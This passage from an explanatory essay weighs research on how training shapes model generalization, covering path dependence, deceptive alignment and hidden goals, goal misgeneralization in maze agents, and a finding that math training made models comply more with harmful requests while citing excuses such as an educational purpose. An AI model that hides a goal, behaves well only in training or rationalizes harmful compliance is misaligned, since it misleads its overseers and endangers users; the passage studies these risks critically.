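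Training can also improve a model's skills while worsening its dispositions. Training on worked math solutions made Ren and colleagues' models better at science and coding but more likely to comply with harmful requests. The models' reasoning sometimes included excuses for complying, such as an educational purpose. Good generalization of a skill is therefore not evidence that a model's safety training has generalized equally well.

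#### What the inference to hidden goals requires

In *Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger ask whether properties such as a model's goal or its deceptiveness vary between training runs. They call training path-dependent if small changes to it can greatly affect how the final model generalizes. Strong path dependence would make results less consistent between laboratories that use similar methods, but it would also make early checks more useful, because a property that appeared early would tend to persist. Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic about how path-dependent training is.

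In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger considers models that behave well in training because doing so serves some other goal. He analyzes strong and weak path dependence separately because researchers have a poor understanding of which solutions training favors. The small cases do not resolve this uncertainty. They show that models with the same training score can behave differently on other inputs, but for a model to have a hidden harmful goal, it must have something like a goal in the first place, the harmful goal must fit the training data as well as the intended one, and training must be reasonably likely to find it.

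Even the existing examples are hard to interpret. The maze agents' apparent goal, for instance, changed once the experimenters tested individual colors. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that nobody can yet show conclusively that a system in such an example has learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It can also be difficult to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill.

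### Which conclusions carry over

The logical gap applies to models of every size, because no test can distinguish rules that agree on all its inputs. Large models train on far more varied data than small ones, which eliminates many rival rules but leaves every rule that fits all of the data.

The experiments also show that models with nearly identical scores on familiar inputs can behave very differently on other inputs. This has happened in arithmetic and grammar tasks, and in models pretrained on ordinary text or images. Equal scores therefore do not guarantee equal behavior, but the experiments do not show that the difference will be large for a particular model and use.

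The failure rates in these small cases do not apply to large models. Two of the ten addition runs got almost no 100-digit sums right, but this gives no reason to expect a fifth of large language models to fail at some other task. The rates were unstable even within a single toy task. For example, small changes to the scale of the initial weights determined which sorting procedure the models learned.

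Researchers also chose many of these tasks because they expected models to find more than one solution, so the tasks probably exaggerate how often seeds matter. But most experiments have too few runs to detect a rare failure. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider it infeasible to repeat their experiment on the most advanced models, which cost far more to train than a maze agent. No one knows what share of those models' pretraining runs would end with a different disposition.
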